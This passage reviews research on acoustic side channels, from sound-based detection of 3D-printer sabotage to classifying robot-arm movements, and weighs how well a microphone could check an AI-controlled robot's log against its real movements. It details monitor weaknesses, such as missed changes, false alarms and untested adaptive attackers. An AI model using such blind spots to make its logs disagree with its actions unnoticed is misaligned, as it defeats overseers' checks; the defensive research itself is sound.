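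Suppose a monitor checked a keyboard's log of its keystrokes with Asonov and Agrawal's classifier, raising an alarm whenever the classifier's first choice differed from the logged key. If the log were accurate, 21% of entries would still set off an alarm. Accepting the logged key if it was among the classifier's first three choices would cut false alarms to 12%, but the monitor would miss more false entries. If the classifier's mistakes were spread evenly over the keyboard, the monitor would miss an entry naming a random wrong key about 7% of the time, up from less than 1%.

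Even a much better classifier would be hard to use for monitoring long tasks. An eavesdropper who identified 98% of a robot's movements would have a nearly complete copy of the job, but a monitor with the same classifier would often raise false alarms. If its errors were independent, it would raise at least one in about 64% of 50-movement jobs in which the robot did exactly what its software reported.

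The corrections that help an eavesdropper can make a monitor less reliable. A language model replaces an unlikely word with a likely one, and Rokka Chhetri's program averaged similar layers to remove stray movements. Both corrections are sensible when the original is probably regular. But a monitor must detect the movement that does not fit, and correcting towards the expected movement could remove it from the reconstruction.

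The published accuracies are therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor would work, and researchers studying eavesdropping had no reason to measure false alarms over weeks of normal operation. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues' 2023 version of *SoK* also notes that most of the experiments took place under controlled laboratory conditions, and that few researchers had tried to use acoustic side channels for defence.

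Unlike an eavesdropper, a monitor's owner can place the microphone openly and as close as necessary, and can train the classifier on the same machine it will check. Training on the same machine avoids the drop in accuracy that Asonov and Agrawal saw when they moved to a second keyboard. Backes and colleagues saw a smaller drop, from 62% to 54% of words recognized, when they trained on one printer and listened to another of the same model.

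The monitor also has the machine's log, so it only has to judge whether the sound fits the logged movement, not identify an unknown one. If there is a recording of the machine doing the same job correctly, the monitor can compare the new recording with that one without identifying the movements, as researchers have done to detect sabotaged 3D prints.

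## Comparing a run with a recording of a correct one

A robot's sound can be checked against a recording of a run known to be correct. Researchers developed this method for 3D printers, where sabotage can be hard to see. *Using Audio to Verify the Integrity of 3D Printed Objects* describes a case in which a team used a phishing attack to add cavities to the design of a drone's propeller. The cavities were invisible in the printed propeller, but it broke in flight and the drone crashed.

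*Detecting Cyber-Physical Attacks in Additive Manufacturing using Digital Audio Signing* (Belikovetsky, Solewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes a check meant to detect tampering with a 3D printer's built-in software as well as with the design. The check runs on a phone next to the printer to keep it independent of the printer's software.

The comparison is useless if somebody sabotaged the reference print. Belikovetsky and colleagues therefore propose that a manufacturer record a print, test the finished part, destructively if necessary, and keep the recording only if the part passes. The manufacturer then encrypts a summary of the recording with a private key and attaches it to the G-code file, and the phone decrypts it with the matching public key. A home user usually can't test the part and would have to judge the first print by experience.

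### From a recording to a fingerprint

Extra commands in the G-code make the printer beep at the start and end of the print, and the program first discards everything recorded outside the beeps. It then resamples the sound from 44,100 readings a second to 2,000. This keeps only frequencies below 1,000 hertz, which carried most of the useful information on the team's printer.

Next, the program computes spectra for overlapping 0.75-second frames that start 0.1 seconds apart. Each spectrum has 50 values, one for every 20 hertz. The program subtracts the recording's average spectrum from each frame's spectrum, which removes constant sounds and some of the differences between microphones.

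Many of the 50 values rise and fall together because a single motor produces sound at several frequencies. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the combinations of values that account for most of the variation. Belikovetsky and colleagues found that three combinations were enough, so three numbers can replace the 50 in each frame. The fingerprint of a ten-minute print is a list of 6,000 of these sets of three numbers.

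To check a later print, the program processes the new recording in the same way, using the three combinations from the reference. It then compares each frame with the reference frame at the same moment by cosine similarity, which treats the two triples as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Suppose the reference frame is (2, 1, 0). A new frame of (4, 2, 0) has the same pattern at twice the strength, so its similarity is 1. A frame of (1, −2, 0) has an unrelated pattern and a similarity of 0. An exactly opposite pattern would have a similarity of −1. Because strength cancels out, a recording that differs from the reference only in loudness matches it.

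The program smooths the result over three frames. It averages the similarity over five-second periods and raises an alarm if the average drops by at least 0.4 and stays down for four periods in a row. A passing noise therefore shouldn't set it off, but an alarm takes about 20 seconds.

### What the fingerprint caught and missed

Belikovetsky and colleagues printed the same cube 15 times. For 12 of the cubes, similarity to the reference stayed mostly between 0.8 and 0.9. Another good print started out of step with the reference, and its similarity was low enough at first to cause a false alarm, but later recovered.

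They then changed individual G-code commands to find the smallest change that the program would notice:

| Change | Detected? |
|---|---|
| One, two or four movements inserted | Yes |
| One, two or four movements removed | Yes |
| One movement lengthened or shortened by 1 cm | Yes |
| One movement lengthened or shortened by 0.5 or 0.2 cm | No |
| Two movements at half speed | Yes |
| Several movements in a different order | Borderline |
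| Two printing movements made without depositing plastic | No |

The team recorded only three tampered prints for some kinds of change, so the table gives a rough idea of the limits rather than reliable detection rates.

The program is good at detecting changes that alter the timing. An extra movement lasts only a moment, but it delays everything after it, so the program compares each later frame with the wrong part of the reference and similarity stays low until the end. Reordering a few movements lowers similarity only briefly, because the print is back in time with the reference once they are over. Belikovetsky and colleagues found this brief drop hard to tell from background noise.

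In the last row of the table, the print head followed the right path at the right speed but left out two lines of plastic. The recording still closely matched the reference, even though a fourth motor feeds the plastic and makes its own sound. The method in the later journal version, *Digital Audio Signature for 3D Printing Integrity* (Belikovetsky, Solewicz and colleagues, 2019), has a similar limitation. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Sounds Odd?*, the method detected internal voids and changes in layer thickness, scale, orientation and fill pattern, but not changes in the amount of plastic or the temperature. It adds that prints with those undetected changes would probably fail from the outset anyway. That may be true of large changes, but two missing lines inside a cube would be easy to overlook.

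Recordings still matched the reference when the team moved the phone to the front or the other side of the printer, and when they used a different phone. Loud noises lowered the similarity only briefly, but the team warned that constant loud noise might cause false alarms. Some printers now have noise cancellation, but *Side-Channel Attacks Survive Noise Cancellation in 3D Printers* (2026) reports that an eavesdropper can still learn information from them.

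### Beeps from the machine under test

The printer beeps at the start and end of a print, and the program uses those beeps to decide which part of the recording to compare. This step therefore depends on software that may have been compromised. The rest of the check needs only the sound the printer makes as it moves, which it has to do to print anything.

Misaligning the two recordings can cause a false alarm even without an intruder, as happened with a correctly printed cube whose recording started out of sync with the reference. A related check that measures the power going to the motors has the same weakness. *Power Consumption-based Detection of Sabotage Attacks in Additive Manufacturing* (2017) notes that software can line up two recordings by matching their patterns, but a consistent signal from the printer makes this easier.

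### Song matching and the three-layer check

In *See No Evil, Hear No Evil, Feel No Evil, Print No Evil?*, Bayens, Le and colleagues (2017) combined sound with two other kinds of evidence. They noticed that the print-monitoring software showed only how much of the G-code the computer had sent to the printer. Like a robot log that records only commands, it didn't show how the print head actually moved.

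Their first layer of checking is acoustic and uses Dejavu, an open-source program that recognises songs. They recorded one good print, cut the recording into slices of 90 or 120 seconds and stored each slice as a separate song. Dejavu identifies sounds by their prominent frequencies and the intervals between them. During a new print, it should recognise the slices in the right order, each with enough matching frequencies to pass a threshold. A slice that is out of order or below the threshold raises an alarm.

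The second layer measures the print head's position with a gyroscope and a sensor that works like an electronic tape measure. The third layer is the only one of the three that examines the finished object. The user supplies plastic containing particles that show up in a medical-style scan, and checks after printing that the particles are in the right places.

The team measured how well the acoustic layer separated good prints from bad ones using the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen good print gets a better score than a randomly chosen bad one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The area was at least 0.98 for a hat-shaped object, but only 0.78 for a plain rectangular block with one of the fill patterns and 90-second slices. The block's G-code repeated several layers exactly, and the team suspected that Dejavu was confusing one part of the print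 with another. If so, the method works best for jobs that are the same from run to run but vary within each run.

The figure fell to about 0.5 in a noisy university workshop where people were talking near the printer. The team also used a different printer and a less directional microphone there, but they attributed the drop to the noise.

In their main example, a printer made part of an artificial knee with a weak honeycomb filling instead of the dense one in the design. The acoustic layer detected the change within six minutes, or 4% of the printing time, because the slices came up in the wrong order.

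The paper's summary reports 100% accuracy in detecting bad prints as they happen. That figure depends on the position sensors, which separated 10 good prints of a single-layer disk from 12 bad ones without error. The test used a Dobot Magician, a small desktop robot arm, which traced the pattern without plastic. The sound experiments used other machines, and 22 traces of one disk are too few to establish a rate of 100%.

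### Time noise

Both fingerprints and song slices assume that a machine takes the same time whenever it repeats a job. Liang, Zonouz and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Side-Channel Based Intrusion Detection System for Additive Manufacturing Systems*, found that a 3D printer's timing varies between runs of the same job. G-code specifies where the print head should go and how fast, but not when. The printer sets its own acceleration and may wait briefly before carrying out a command. Mechanical parts and heaters add further delays, and the recording equipment sometimes drops data.

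The resulting timing differences, called time noise, are tiny compared with the length of a print, but they can add up. In one good print, the sound drifted by up to 1.3 seconds from the reference. Acceleration and electrical measurements showed almost the same drift, so it came from the printer rather than the microphone.

If frames are 0.1 seconds apart, a drift of 1.3 seconds means each frame is compared with one 13 places away from its match, when the print head may have been moving in a different direction. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a good print, compared without realignment, differed from the reference as much as a sabotaged print did.

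The build-up of small delays may not have been obvious in the earlier experiments because the cubes printed so quickly. Belikovetsky and colleagues tested 20-second sections that each covered four layers, and at that rate a 40-layer cube takes little more than three minutes. The prints that Liang and colleagues plotted lasted 40 minutes or more, which left much more time for delays to accumulate. *Actuator Power Signatures Defend Against Additive Manufacturing Sabotage Attacks* describes a later method from the Ben-Gurion group, based on the power going to the motors. The method detected every change to a movement command in its tests, but the paper still lists the gradual accumulation of deviations as one of the limitations to overcome.

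### How NSYNC realigns two recordings

Liang and colleagues' system, NSYNC, tracks how far the new recording has drifted from the reference and corrects for it. The two recordings must start together. On one of the two printers tested, NSYNC took the new recording four seconds at a time, moving forward two seconds at each step, and searched nearby in the reference for the best match.

Suppose NSYNC has tracked a drift of 0.5 seconds so far. It slides the next four-second window along the reference, trying every drift from −1.5 to 2.5 seconds. For each drift, it calculates the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two signals rise and fall together and 0 when they are unrelated. It gives extra weight to drifts close to 0.5 seconds, because a repetitive sound can match equally well in several places.

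If the best match is at 0.8 seconds, NSYNC records 0.8 seconds as the drift for this window. But it moves the centre of the next search only a tenth of the way there, to 0.53 seconds, so that one bad match can't shift the search far.

NSYNC then raises an alarm if any of three quantities is too high:

- the sum of all the changes in drift from one window to the next;
- the size of the drift itself;
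- the difference in sound that remains after realignment, calculated as one minus the correlation coefficient.

The first of these works because the best match moves gradually in a good print. In a sabotaged print, there may be no stretch of the reference that fits, so the best match jumps back and forth and the sum grows quickly. NSYNC ignores brief spikes in the other two by using the lowest of the last few values.

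The limits come from good prints alone, so nobody has to predict what an attack would sound like. NSYNC takes the peak value from each of a set of good prints and sets the limit at

highest peak + 0.3 × (highest peak − lowest peak)

If the peaks ranged from 10 to 20, the limit would be 23. A multiplier larger than 0.3 would cause fewer false alarms but miss more sabotage.

### NSYNC's results

The researchers printed a small gear 151 times on each of two printers, an Ultimaker 3 and a Rostock Max V3. For each printer, they used one good print as the reference, 50 to set the limits and 100 to test the system. They also sabotaged another 100 prints per printer, 20 in each of five ways: an internal void, a different fill pattern, a 5% lower speed, thicker layers, and a 5% smaller gear.

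The researchers recorded six signals: sound, acceleration, magnetic field, electric potential, temperature and the total current drawn by the printer. They dropped the last two, which had little to do with the printer's movements. Sound was one of the best signals. With sound alone, NSYNC detected all 200 sabotaged prints and raised false alarms on 2 of the 200 good ones.

The team also ran the two earlier acoustic methods on the same prints:

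| Method, using sound only | Good prints that set off an alarm: Ultimaker | Good prints that set off an alarm: Rostock |
|---|---|---|
| Belikovetsky and colleagues | 100% | 31% |
| Bayens and colleagues, 90-second slices | 100% | 51% |
| Bayens and colleagues, 120-second slices | 100% | 30% |
| Liang and colleagues (NSYNC) | 2% | 0% |

All of them detected every sabotaged print, but on the Ultimaker the earlier methods did so by raising an alarm every time.

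Liang and colleagues emphasise an accuracy of 0.99 for NSYNC, compared with 0.50 to 0.88 for five earlier systems. Accuracy here is the average of the share of sabotaged prints detected and the share of good prints accepted, so a system that always or never raised an alarm would get 0.50. The figures are averages over both printers and several signals, not results for sound alone. The comparison puts some of the earlier systems at a disadvantage. One was designed for the current in individual motors, which the team could not measure, so they gave it other signals. Bayens and colleagues had not explained how to set thresholds for a new printer, so Liang and colleagues had to use their own method.

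Realignment solved the problem of false alarms on these two printers. The detection rate is less informative because four of the five kinds of sabotage changed movements throughout the print. A single missing movement, which Belikovetsky and colleagues could detect in a short recording, would be a harder test.

The sum of changes in drift was enough by itself to detect every sabotaged print without a false alarm. On the Ultimaker, comparing the realigned sound waves directly detected only 8% of the sabotaged prints, although comparing their spectrograms detected all of them. Liang and colleagues concluded that timing is a better sign of sabotage than the strength of the signal.

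Half of the test prints were sabotaged, far more than any factory would expect. If one print in 1,000 were sabotaged and the false alarm rate stayed at the 1% found in these tests, only about one alarm in eleven would be genuine. For a print that takes an hour, a manufacturer might accept that and inspect every part that set off an alarm.

### Checking against the instructions

A printer's sound can be compared with its G-code instead of a reference recording, as Chhetri, Canedo and Al Faruque (2016) did in *KCAD*. Chhetri is the Rokka Chhetri who had reconstructed printed objects from their sound, an attack that KCAD adapts for defence. The program learns from training prints how the printer's sound relates to its commands. During a later print, it estimates the movements from the sound and checks whether they match the G-code.

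This means the printer can check an object it has never made before. The patent for the method, *Information leakage-aware computer aided cyber-physical manufacturing*, points out that recording a baseline for each object defeats the purpose of a machine meant for rapid prototyping.

KCAD's published accuracy of 77.45% is the share of all samples, changed and unchanged, that the program judged correctly, though Belikovetsky and colleagues cite it as a detection rate. Slides from a talk by Chhetri, Wan and Al Faruque, in *Cross-Domain Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give separate figures for changes in speed, distance and axis. The program detected 78% to 87% of the changes, depending on the type, and raised false alarms on 20% to 34% of the unchanged samples. If those rates apply to individual movements, an ordinary print with thousands of movements would set off hundreds of false alarms.

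To compare a sound with a command, the program also has to know which part of the recording belongs to which command. Liang and Beyah note that KCAD assumes somebody has already split the recording correctly, and two years later Liang and colleagues still considered it unclear how to do this.

Liang and Beyah used the control code to synthesise the sound that their printer's three main motors should make, so that they could compare it with the real recording. They presented this only as a preliminary example and gave no detection rates. Another system for printers, Sophos, also models the G-code and can detect an attack on the first print of an object, according to *Spatiotemporal G-code modeling for secure FDM-based 3D printing*.

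### Jobs that do not repeat

The fingerprint, the song slices and NSYNC all depend on the machine repeating exactly the same job. Raheem Beyah, who worked on the last two, says in ASME's *Protecting a New World of 3D-Printed Products* that when he prints the same thing again, "the printer should sound the exact same way".

Even in 3D printing, there may be no earlier recording of the same part. Artificial knees, for example, differ slightly between patients. Bayens and colleagues suggest printing a standard knee from time to time and checking the sound of that print, while relying on the position sensors and the scan for each patient's own part. The sound then shows only how the printer behaved during these test prints.

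A robot controlled by an AI model has this problem with almost every task. If a cup is 10 cm further left than it was yesterday, the arm has to move differently to pick it up. The fingerprint method detected a change of 1 cm in one printing movement. Such a change is a sign of sabotage in a printer, but a robot's task may require it.

The robot may also need a different number of movements. When π0 failed to grasp the cup and went back for it, the extra movement was the right response, but a comparison with a recording of a successful first attempt would flag it just as it would flag a command inserted by an intruder. A general-purpose model adds further variation because it may use different tools or a different order of actions, and the arm may stand still for several seconds while the model selects the next action.

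Realignment can't make up for these differences. NSYNC corrects small changes in the timing of the same movements, and it searched only two seconds either side of the expected position on the Ultimaker and a tenth of a second on the Rostock. A wider search might realign the recordings after a pause, but it would not find a match for a movement missing from the reference.

Some robots, such as welding arms in factories, may run the same program thousands of times. *Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Additive Manufacturing with Untrusted Controllers* (Liang, Etigowni and colleagues, 2021) suggests that its method could monitor machines other than printers. An AI-controlled robot could also perform a fixed set of test movements between tasks, much like the standard knee. A change in the sound might reveal a worn gear or altered motor settings, but a normal result would not confirm the log of the task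 before or after the test.

KCAD's approach suits a changing task better, because it needs a list of intended movements rather than a recording. A printer has the whole list before it starts, but a model-driven robot produces its list as it goes along, and the controller often works out the detailed path. If the controller is suspect, a separate system would have to record each command and predict the movement that should follow. The monitor would also have to recognise that movement by its sound, whatever the order of movements and wherever each one begins.

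## Recognising a robot arm's movements from sound

Two studies have tested whether a program can identify a robot arm's movements from their sound. Both used the uArm Swift Pro, a desktop arm about 28 cm tall. In *Fingerprinting Robot Movements via Acoustic Side Channel*, Shah, Ahmed and Nagaraja (2022) treated the sound as a leak that an eavesdropper could exploit. In *WaveVerif*, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) used it to check whether a robot was doing what its operators expected. Shishir Nagaraja worked on both studies, and *WaveVerif* reuses the earlier study's movements, speeds and microphone distances, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated laboratories would be.

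### The arm and its seven movements

The uArm follows G-code, as 3D printers do, but moving its hand along one axis can take more than one motor. The printers in the earlier experiments had separate motors for each axis, so identifying the motor also identified the axis. The uArm has one motor that turns the base and two more, on the left and right, that drive the links of the arm, while the X, Y and Z coordinates in the G-code describe the path of the hand. Lifting the hand straight up uses both link motors, and reaching straight out uses the same two in different proportions. A program therefore has to distinguish mixtures of the same few sounds.

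Both studies sort the sound into seven classes of movement: along one axis (X, Y or Z, where Z is vertical), along two at once (XY, XZ or YZ), and along all three (XYZ). Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. The classes do not distinguish up from down or left from right, so a correct answer of "Z" does not show whether the arm rose or fell.

### What an eavesdropper could recognise

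The eavesdropper in the 2022 study is an insider, such as a technician who leaves a phone near the robot and sells the recordings to a competitor. Shah and colleagues also worry about surgical robots, because hospitals record operations for teaching and the sound might reveal the procedure. Their experiments covered simple movements and warehouse tasks, not surgery.

The team put the arm on a table with a phone 30 cm away. According to Shah's doctoral thesis, *Security of Robotic Workflows* (2022), which describes the same experiments in more detail, the room was a computer lab for about 15 people, and the recordings may have picked up chatter, typing and rolling chairs. Each recording began before the movement and ended after it. The program calculated 21 features, 14 of them MFCCs, and averaged each over the recording. A small neural network then chose one of the seven classes. The team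 had 27,200 movement samples and used 60% to train the network, 20% to tune it and 20% to test it.

In the baseline test, the arm moved 1 mm at 12.5 mm a second, the shortest and slowest movement in the study. The network named 75% of these movements correctly. Precision ranged from 61% for Z to 85% for YZ, and recall from 65% for XZ to 81% for X. Shah reports that the network tended to confuse movements that included vertical motion with one another, and suggests that vertical movements are harder to recognise because they don't bring the arm closer to the phone. That can only be part of the reason, since YZ also includes vertical motion and had the highest precision.

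Faster movements were no easier to recognise than the slowest ones. The network named the direction correctly 66% of the time at 25 mm a second, 58% at 50, 60% at 75 and 66% at 100. The researchers had expected the higher pitch of a faster motor to help. They could hear the change in pitch themselves, but the features apparently did not capture it well. These figures don't measure whether the network could tell one speed from another.

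Moving the phone away had a larger effect. Accuracy fell from 75% at 30 cm to 65% at 50 cm and 54% at 100 cm. In open air, sound is about one-eleventh as intense at 100 cm as at 30 cm, so some loss is unsurprising. Recognition of the combined movements declined most. At 100 cm, the network found only a third of the XYZ movements, and only a third of its XYZ labels were right.

#### Whole tasks

Shah and colleagues also recorded four complete tasks, which they call workflows: pushing, pulling, picking up and placing an object, and packing. They copied the movements from published datasets for larger robots and varied them slightly to imitate wear and imperfect calibration. The network identified 64% of the recordings correctly according to the results table, or about 62% according to the text. The test set contained only about 130 of the 658 samples.

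The average combines very different results for different movements. Precision and recall were between 96% and 100% for pick-and-place and packing. For pushing and pulling, the published figures imply that the network was right only about a third of the time, while choosing between the two at random would have been right half the time.

The method is likely to confuse pushes with pulls, because a pull is roughly a push in reverse and averaging a feature over a whole recording discards the order of the sounds. A recording played backwards would have almost the same 21 averages as the original. Any difference between a push and a pull would have to come from the motors sounding different in the two directions, and stepper motors sound almost the same in both.

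#### Phone calls and the suction pump

In another experiment, the team compressed the recordings with Opus, which many internet calling services use, and trained the network on the result. Accuracy on the baseline movements rose to about 90%. It was still 89% when the simulated connection lost half of its data packets.

Compression discards information, so it can't have added any about the movements. Shah and colleagues suggest that Opus preserved the sound of the movement better than the background, and Shah shows spectrograms in which the movement stands out more clearly after compression. If so, the 75% result in the baseline test depended more on how the program processed the sound than on how much information the sound contained about the movements. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

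In the thesis, Shah also tried to estimate the weight of packages from the noise of the suction pump that the uArm uses to lift them. The pump sounded the same whether it was lifting nothing or various objects. *Noise2Weight*, a study of drones, had more success at estimating weight from sound.

 

*Noise2Weight* (2020) reports that a drone's sound reveals the weight of its payload. The propellers that make the noise also hold up the payload, so they must produce more thrust when it is heavier.

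The 2022 paper mentions in passing that recognising whole workflows might help with auditing, because someone could investigate a robot whose sound differed from the usual pattern. *WaveVerif* develops this idea.

### From eavesdropping to checking

Erdogan and colleagues designed their check for a robot whose software an attacker may control. A classifier identifies each movement from the recorded sound, and if the result doesn't match the expected command, something is wrong.

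The program describes each stretch of sound with 27 features, and the team compared four kinds of classifier:

- A support vector machine (SVM) treats each set of features as a point in space and looks for the boundaries that best separate the classes.
- A deep neural network (DNN) passes the features through several layers of connected units, much like the network in the 2022 study.
- A convolutional neural network (CNN) looks for patterns among neighbouring values.
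- A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads its input in order and keeps a memory of what came before.

The RNN could make little use of its memory. Its input was the same list of 27 summary values, rearranged to look like a short sequence, so it did not include how the sound changed over time.

On the baseline movements, the DNN and the CNN were right 85% of the time, the SVM 83% and the RNN 80%. The results for each movement vary much more than that. The ranges below cover all four classifiers:

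| Movement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| X | 97–99% | 98–99% |
| Y | 96–98% | 95–99% |
| Z | 90–95% | 92–95% |
| XY | 97–98% | 94–97% |
| XZ | 66–73% | 54–74% |
| YZ | 54–67% | 55–61% |
| XYZ | 60–74% | 67–80% |

Four of the movements were easy to recognise and three were hard. Purely vertical movement was among the easy ones, although Erdogan and colleagues repeat the suggestion that vertical movement produces less useful sound for the microphone to record. Recognition became difficult when the arm moved vertically and horizontally at once.

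The table also shows that the DNN seldom applied the labels X, Y, Z or XY wrongly, so it must have given most of the XZ, YZ and XYZ movements that it missed another of those three labels. The published figures imply that it did so for at least four in five of them. The DNN could usually detect that the arm was moving diagonally up or down, but often got the horizontal direction wrong.

Speed made less difference than in 2022. Accuracy ranged from 70%, for the RNN at 25 mm a second, to 86%, for the DNN at 100 mm a second, and it generally rose with speed.

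#### Filtering out noise

Both teams cleaned up their recordings to try to improve their results, but neither gained much. Shah and colleagues removed a strong tone at 60 hertz, which they took for hum from the electricity supply, and all sound outside the range of human hearing. Accuracy fell from 75% to 74%. British mains electricity alternates at 50 hertz, so if they made the recordings at their own university in Glasgow, the tone may have come from something else, possibly the robot.

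Erdogan and colleagues turned down the quietest parts of the recordings, which left accuracy the same for the CNN and about a percentage point lower for the others. They also removed everything above 1,000 hertz, because most of the robot's sound energy lay below that. This lowered the CNN's accuracy from 85% to 79% and the RNN's from 80% to 75%. Recognition of the simple movements hardly worsened, but the DNN's recall for the combined movement YZ fell from 61% to 22%, so the higher frequencies evidently help to distinguish combined movements. Belikovetsky and colleagues discarded the same frequencies when they made fingerprints of 3D prints, so a cutoff that works for a printer may not work for a robot arm.

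### Where the two studies disagree

The newer study reports higher accuracy throughout, but the pattern of its results is also different. The effect of microphone distance is one example:

| Microphone distance | Shah and colleagues | SVM (2025) | DNN (2025) | RNN (2025) | CNN (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 75% | 85% | 86% | 81% | 88% |
| 50 cm | 65% | 88% | 90% | 85% | 92% |
| 100 cm | 54% | 83% | 84% | 80% | 87% |

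In the 2022 study, accuracy fell by about ten percentage points with each increase in microphone distance. In the 2025 study, all four classifiers did best at 50 cm and only slightly worse at 100 cm than at 30 cm. Erdogan and colleagues had expected accuracy to fall steadily with distance, and they suggest that the microphone's position and angle may matter more than they had assumed.

The figures for individual movements are even odder. At 100 cm, the SVM recognised 99% of X movements, up from 87% at 30 cm, but only 65% of XZ movements, down from 82%. Greater distance alone should not make one movement much easier to recognise and another much harder. Something else probably changed between the recordings, such as the angle of the phone, the background noise or the way the room reflected the sound. Three distances are too few to show how far away the method would work.

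The workflows changed places as well. This table compares the 2022 network with the DNN, the best of the 2025 classifiers on this test:

| Workflow | Precision, 2022 | Recall, 2022 | Precision, 2025 | Recall, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 37% | 16% | 84% | 88% |
| Pull | 31% | 59% | 87% | 85% |
| Pick-and-place | 100% | 96% | 84% | 81% |
| Packing | 97% | 100% | 90% | 92% |

Overall accuracy on the workflows was 86% for the DNN, 84% for the SVM and the CNN, and 74% for the RNN. Pushing and pulling, which the earlier network could not distinguish, are now about as easy to recognise as the other workflows. Pick-and-place, which had been recognised almost perfectly, became the hardest of the four, and the RNN identified only 52% of its cases.

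Better features or classifiers could explain the improvement for pushing and pulling, but not the decline for pick-and-place. A difference in what the programs classified might explain that decline. The 2022 network received averages over a whole workflow, and pick-and-place contains an unusual variety of movements, whereas *WaveVerif* analyses one-second chunks of sound. If the team also split the workflow recordings into chunks, one second of pick-and-place may have contained only a short sideways movement, which could equally have come from another task.

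The push and pull results matter for checking a robot's log because they are the closest either study comes to testing direction. If a log records a push when the arm pulled, the seven movement classes can't reveal the error. The two studies have opposite results for push and pull.

### Distance, duration and the test data

A discrepancy in *WaveVerif* makes its headline accuracy harder to interpret. The paper calls 30 cm the starting point for microphone distance, but its baseline results match those for 100 cm instead. All 14 of the RNN's precision and recall figures are the same in the baseline and 100 cm results, and so are 13 of the SVM's 14. The figures for the DNN and the CNN are similar but not identical.

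The baseline recordings may have been made from 100 cm away. In that case, the published 80% to 85% is the accuracy at the least favourable of the three distances, and the method looks better than that figure suggests. Alternatively, the labels for 30 cm and 100 cm may have been swapped. That would make the baseline consistent with the text, but accuracy would still peak at 50 cm, whereas in the 2022 study it declined steadily with distance.

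The speed results contain a similar coincidence. For the RNN, 13 of the 14 figures are the same at 25 and 50 mm a second. Erdogan and colleagues note this but do not explain it. Two separate sets of recordings would be very unlikely to produce so many identical figures, so the team may have tested the same data twice or copied a column by mistake.

#### Movements shorter than the analysed sound

A 1 mm movement takes 0.08 seconds at 12.5 mm a second. If a one-second chunk contains one such movement, the other 92% of it is silence, background noise or the arm settling. The earlier study had a similar problem. Its program calculated each spectrum from 8,192 readings, or about 0.19 seconds of sound, which is more than twice as long as the movement.

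This ought to make longer movements easier to recognise, since they fill more of the chunk. The next table gives the accuracy for each length of movement, with durations that assume the arm kept to its baseline speed:

| Length of movement | Duration | Shah and colleagues | DNN (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.08 s | 75% | 85% |
| 2 mm | 0.16 s | 76% | 89% |
| 5 mm | 0.4 s | 72% | 92% |
| 10 mm | 0.8 s | 57% | 88% |
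| 25 mm | 2 s | 64% | 84% |
| 50 mm | 4 s | 74% | 91% |

Accuracy does not rise steadily with the length of the movement in either study. The DNN did about as well with a movement that filled a twelfth of the chunk as with one that lasted two seconds. Erdogan and colleagues conclude that a movement keeps its acoustic fingerprint whatever its length. They attribute the dip at 25 mm to possible distortion in the recording, though that wouldn't explain why accuracy recovered at 50 mm.

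The arm may have repeated the short movements several times within each second, which would explain why they were so easy to recognise. Otherwise, the classifier must have recognised them from a very brief sound or also used something in the other 92% of the chunk.

#### Recognising the recording

A classifier can use background sound to label movements if chunks from the same recording appear in both the training and the test data. Suppose a one-minute recording of X movements is split into 60 chunks, and the classifier trains on 48 of them. The other 12 share the same phone position, fan noise and hum. The classifier could label them correctly by recognising the recording, and would then do much worse on recordings from another day. Shulman (2026), in *EchoHawk*, calls this session-level data leakage and measures its effect in a study of detecting drones by sound.

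To keep chunks from one recording together, researchers assign whole recordings to either training or testing, preferably with the test recordings from a different session. Erdogan and colleagues describe the split for their SVM as stratified, meaning that each movement makes up the same share of both sets. Chunks from one recording can still end up in both sets under a stratified split.

Leakage would explain several of the results. Accuracy depends little on how much of the chunk the movement fills or how far away the microphone is, and the classifiers can now tell pushing from pulling. But classifiers that recognised the recordings rather than the movements should also have done well on XZ, YZ and XYZ, and these got many of them wrong. Leakage therefore can't be the main explanation for all the results, unless the recordings of those three movements had very similar backgrounds. A test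 on recordings from a new session would settle the question and take little work.

### What remains untested

*WaveVerif* proposes a method of verification, but its experiments tested only how well classifiers could identify the arm's ordinary movements from sound. The researchers did not test whether the method could detect a command altered on its way to the motors or a false log. They therefore published no detection rate for false log entries and no false alarm rate.

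Because this is closed-set classification, the program would name one of the seven movements even if the arm stood still. Shah ran an open-world test, which includes unfamiliar cases, on a different attack that used the robot's encrypted network traffic, but not on the sound attack.

Neither team tested whether the sound reveals how far the arm moved. Their tables show how accurately the classifiers identified the direction of 5 mm or 50 mm movements. If an arm moved 5 mm along X but its log recorded 50 mm, a classifier that correctly identified the direction would not detect the error.

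Each study used a single robot, in a room much quieter than a factory. Erdogan and colleagues expect their trained classifiers to work on other robots because most robots produce sound in similar ways. Asonov and Agrawal got poor results on a second keyboard, which is a reason to doubt this. Testing the classifiers on even a second uArm would be useful.

Shah suggests that a full-sized industrial arm might be easier to recognise because its motors need more power and may make more noise. But it might be harder to recognise because some manufacturers use materials that dampen sound. The thesis leaves this question to future work. The experiments also did not include an adaptive adversary, an attacker who knows about the microphone and tries to defeat it.

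There appears to be no published follow-up on a larger arm, a wheeled robot or a humanoid. Most research on robots and sound has had other aims. *Acoustic Sensing for Universal Jamming Grippers* (2026) reviews work in which sound helps to detect worn tools and faulty motors, identify household objects and guide a peg into a hole. In one of these studies, a sensor inside a soft robotic finger estimated where the finger was touching something, how hard, and what the object was made of. The estimates were more reliable when the finger produced its own sound and the sensor measured how contact changed it.

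## What agreement between sound and log proves

Suppose a robot's log lists 20 movements and a microphone has recorded the whole job. To check the log against the recording, a program has to find the stretch of sound that belongs to each entry, predict what the logged movement should sound like, score how well the sound matches the prediction, and decide whether to raise an alarm. Researchers have shown parts of this process on robots, but there appears to be no published test of all of it together.

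### From a recording to a verdict

Erdogan and colleagues knew which movement each recording contained, so they could cit it into one-second chunks and label every chunk with that movement, without aligning the recording with a log. In an ordinary job, a one-second chunk may contain the end of one movement and the start of the next. The log's timestamps help locate each movement in the recording, but only if the robot's clock agrees with the recorder's. If the clocks are half a second apart and each movement lasts half a second, the program will compare every entry with its neighbour's sound. NSYNC corrects for time noise on 3D printers by matching one recording with another, but a log contains no sound to match.

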